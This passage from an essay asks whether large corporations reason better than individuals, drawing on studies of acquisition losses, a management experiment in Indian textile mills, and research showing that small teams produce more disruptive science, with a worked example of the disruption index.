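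### Acquisitions

The work of buying another company cannot be fully divided. Hundreds of lawyers and accountants can examine the target's books in parallel, but somebody still has to decide whether to buy it.

Large companies have often done this badly. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz measured how much the market value of American buyers changed when they announced acquisitions. From 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. In all of the 1980s, buyers' shareholders lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. A few very large losses by highly valued companies caused the later total. Without those deals, shareholders would have gained overall.

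In an earlier study of 12,023 acquisitions between 1980 and 2001, the same three economists found that small buyers' shares did about two percentage points better than large buyers' when deals were announced. If size made companies better at such decisions, large buyers should have done better.

A fall in the share price reflects only investors' opinions, which may be about the buyer as well as the deal. For example, investors may suspect that a company paying with its own shares thinks they are overpriced. Still, losses this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that big corporations are superhuman at strategy.

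The usual defence is that bad acquisitions reflect managers' private interests rather than poor reasoning. Running a bigger company brings a chief executive more pay and prestige, so he may knowingly overpay for a competitor to advance his own career.

This defends the executive's intelligence better than the corporation's. If a corporation is an agent with its own goals, it has failed to keep its parts working towards them. We would not excuse a person's bad plans because each half of his brain had a sensible plan. An individual who owns her business outright can also make foolish acquisitions, but she has no manager who profits from them at her expense.

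### Ordinary management

A field experiment in Indian textile mills helps separate private interests from a failure to see a better strategy. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen plants free advice from a consulting firm and compared them with plants that received much less help. The consultants introduced practices routine in many factories elsewhere, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

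Families owned and ran these firms, so the people making the decisions would have received most of the extra profit. Private interests are therefore a poor explanation for why they had not already made the changes. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main reason was a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. The firms were not instrumentally efficient relative to the consultants, who spotted the error and also stayed for months to help correct it.

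But the mills had a few hundred employees each, so they are a poor guide to a company like Google. The better strategy came from a large international consulting firm that had seen many other factories, so the experiment compares a medium-sized organisation with a much larger one that knew more. When Bloom and colleagues returned years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time.

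### Small teams and new ideas

Originality might be another thing that people can't produce faster by adding colleagues. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tested this in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each work changed the direction of its field. For a scientific paper, the measure is

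D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of the earlier work it cites, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the earlier work. If a is 60 and b and c are both 20, D is 0.4. A high score suggests the paper replaced earlier work, because later researchers no longer felt the need to cite that work. A negative score suggests it developed existing ideas.

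Scores tended to fall as teams grew. Large teams built more on recent and popular work, while small teams drew on older, less well-known ideas and often waited longer for recognition. The same pattern appeared in papers, patents and software.

This does not show that adding people makes a team less original. Nobody assigned the researchers to teams at random, and some problems that need a large team, such as measuring a known particle more precisely, leave little room for new ideas. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence. Developing an idea can be worth more than having it, and often only a large team can do that work.

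A corporation can respond by dividing its researchers into small teams, and many do. Together, the teams will produce more new ideas than any one of them could. But each idea will still come from a few people, who could have had it somewhere else.
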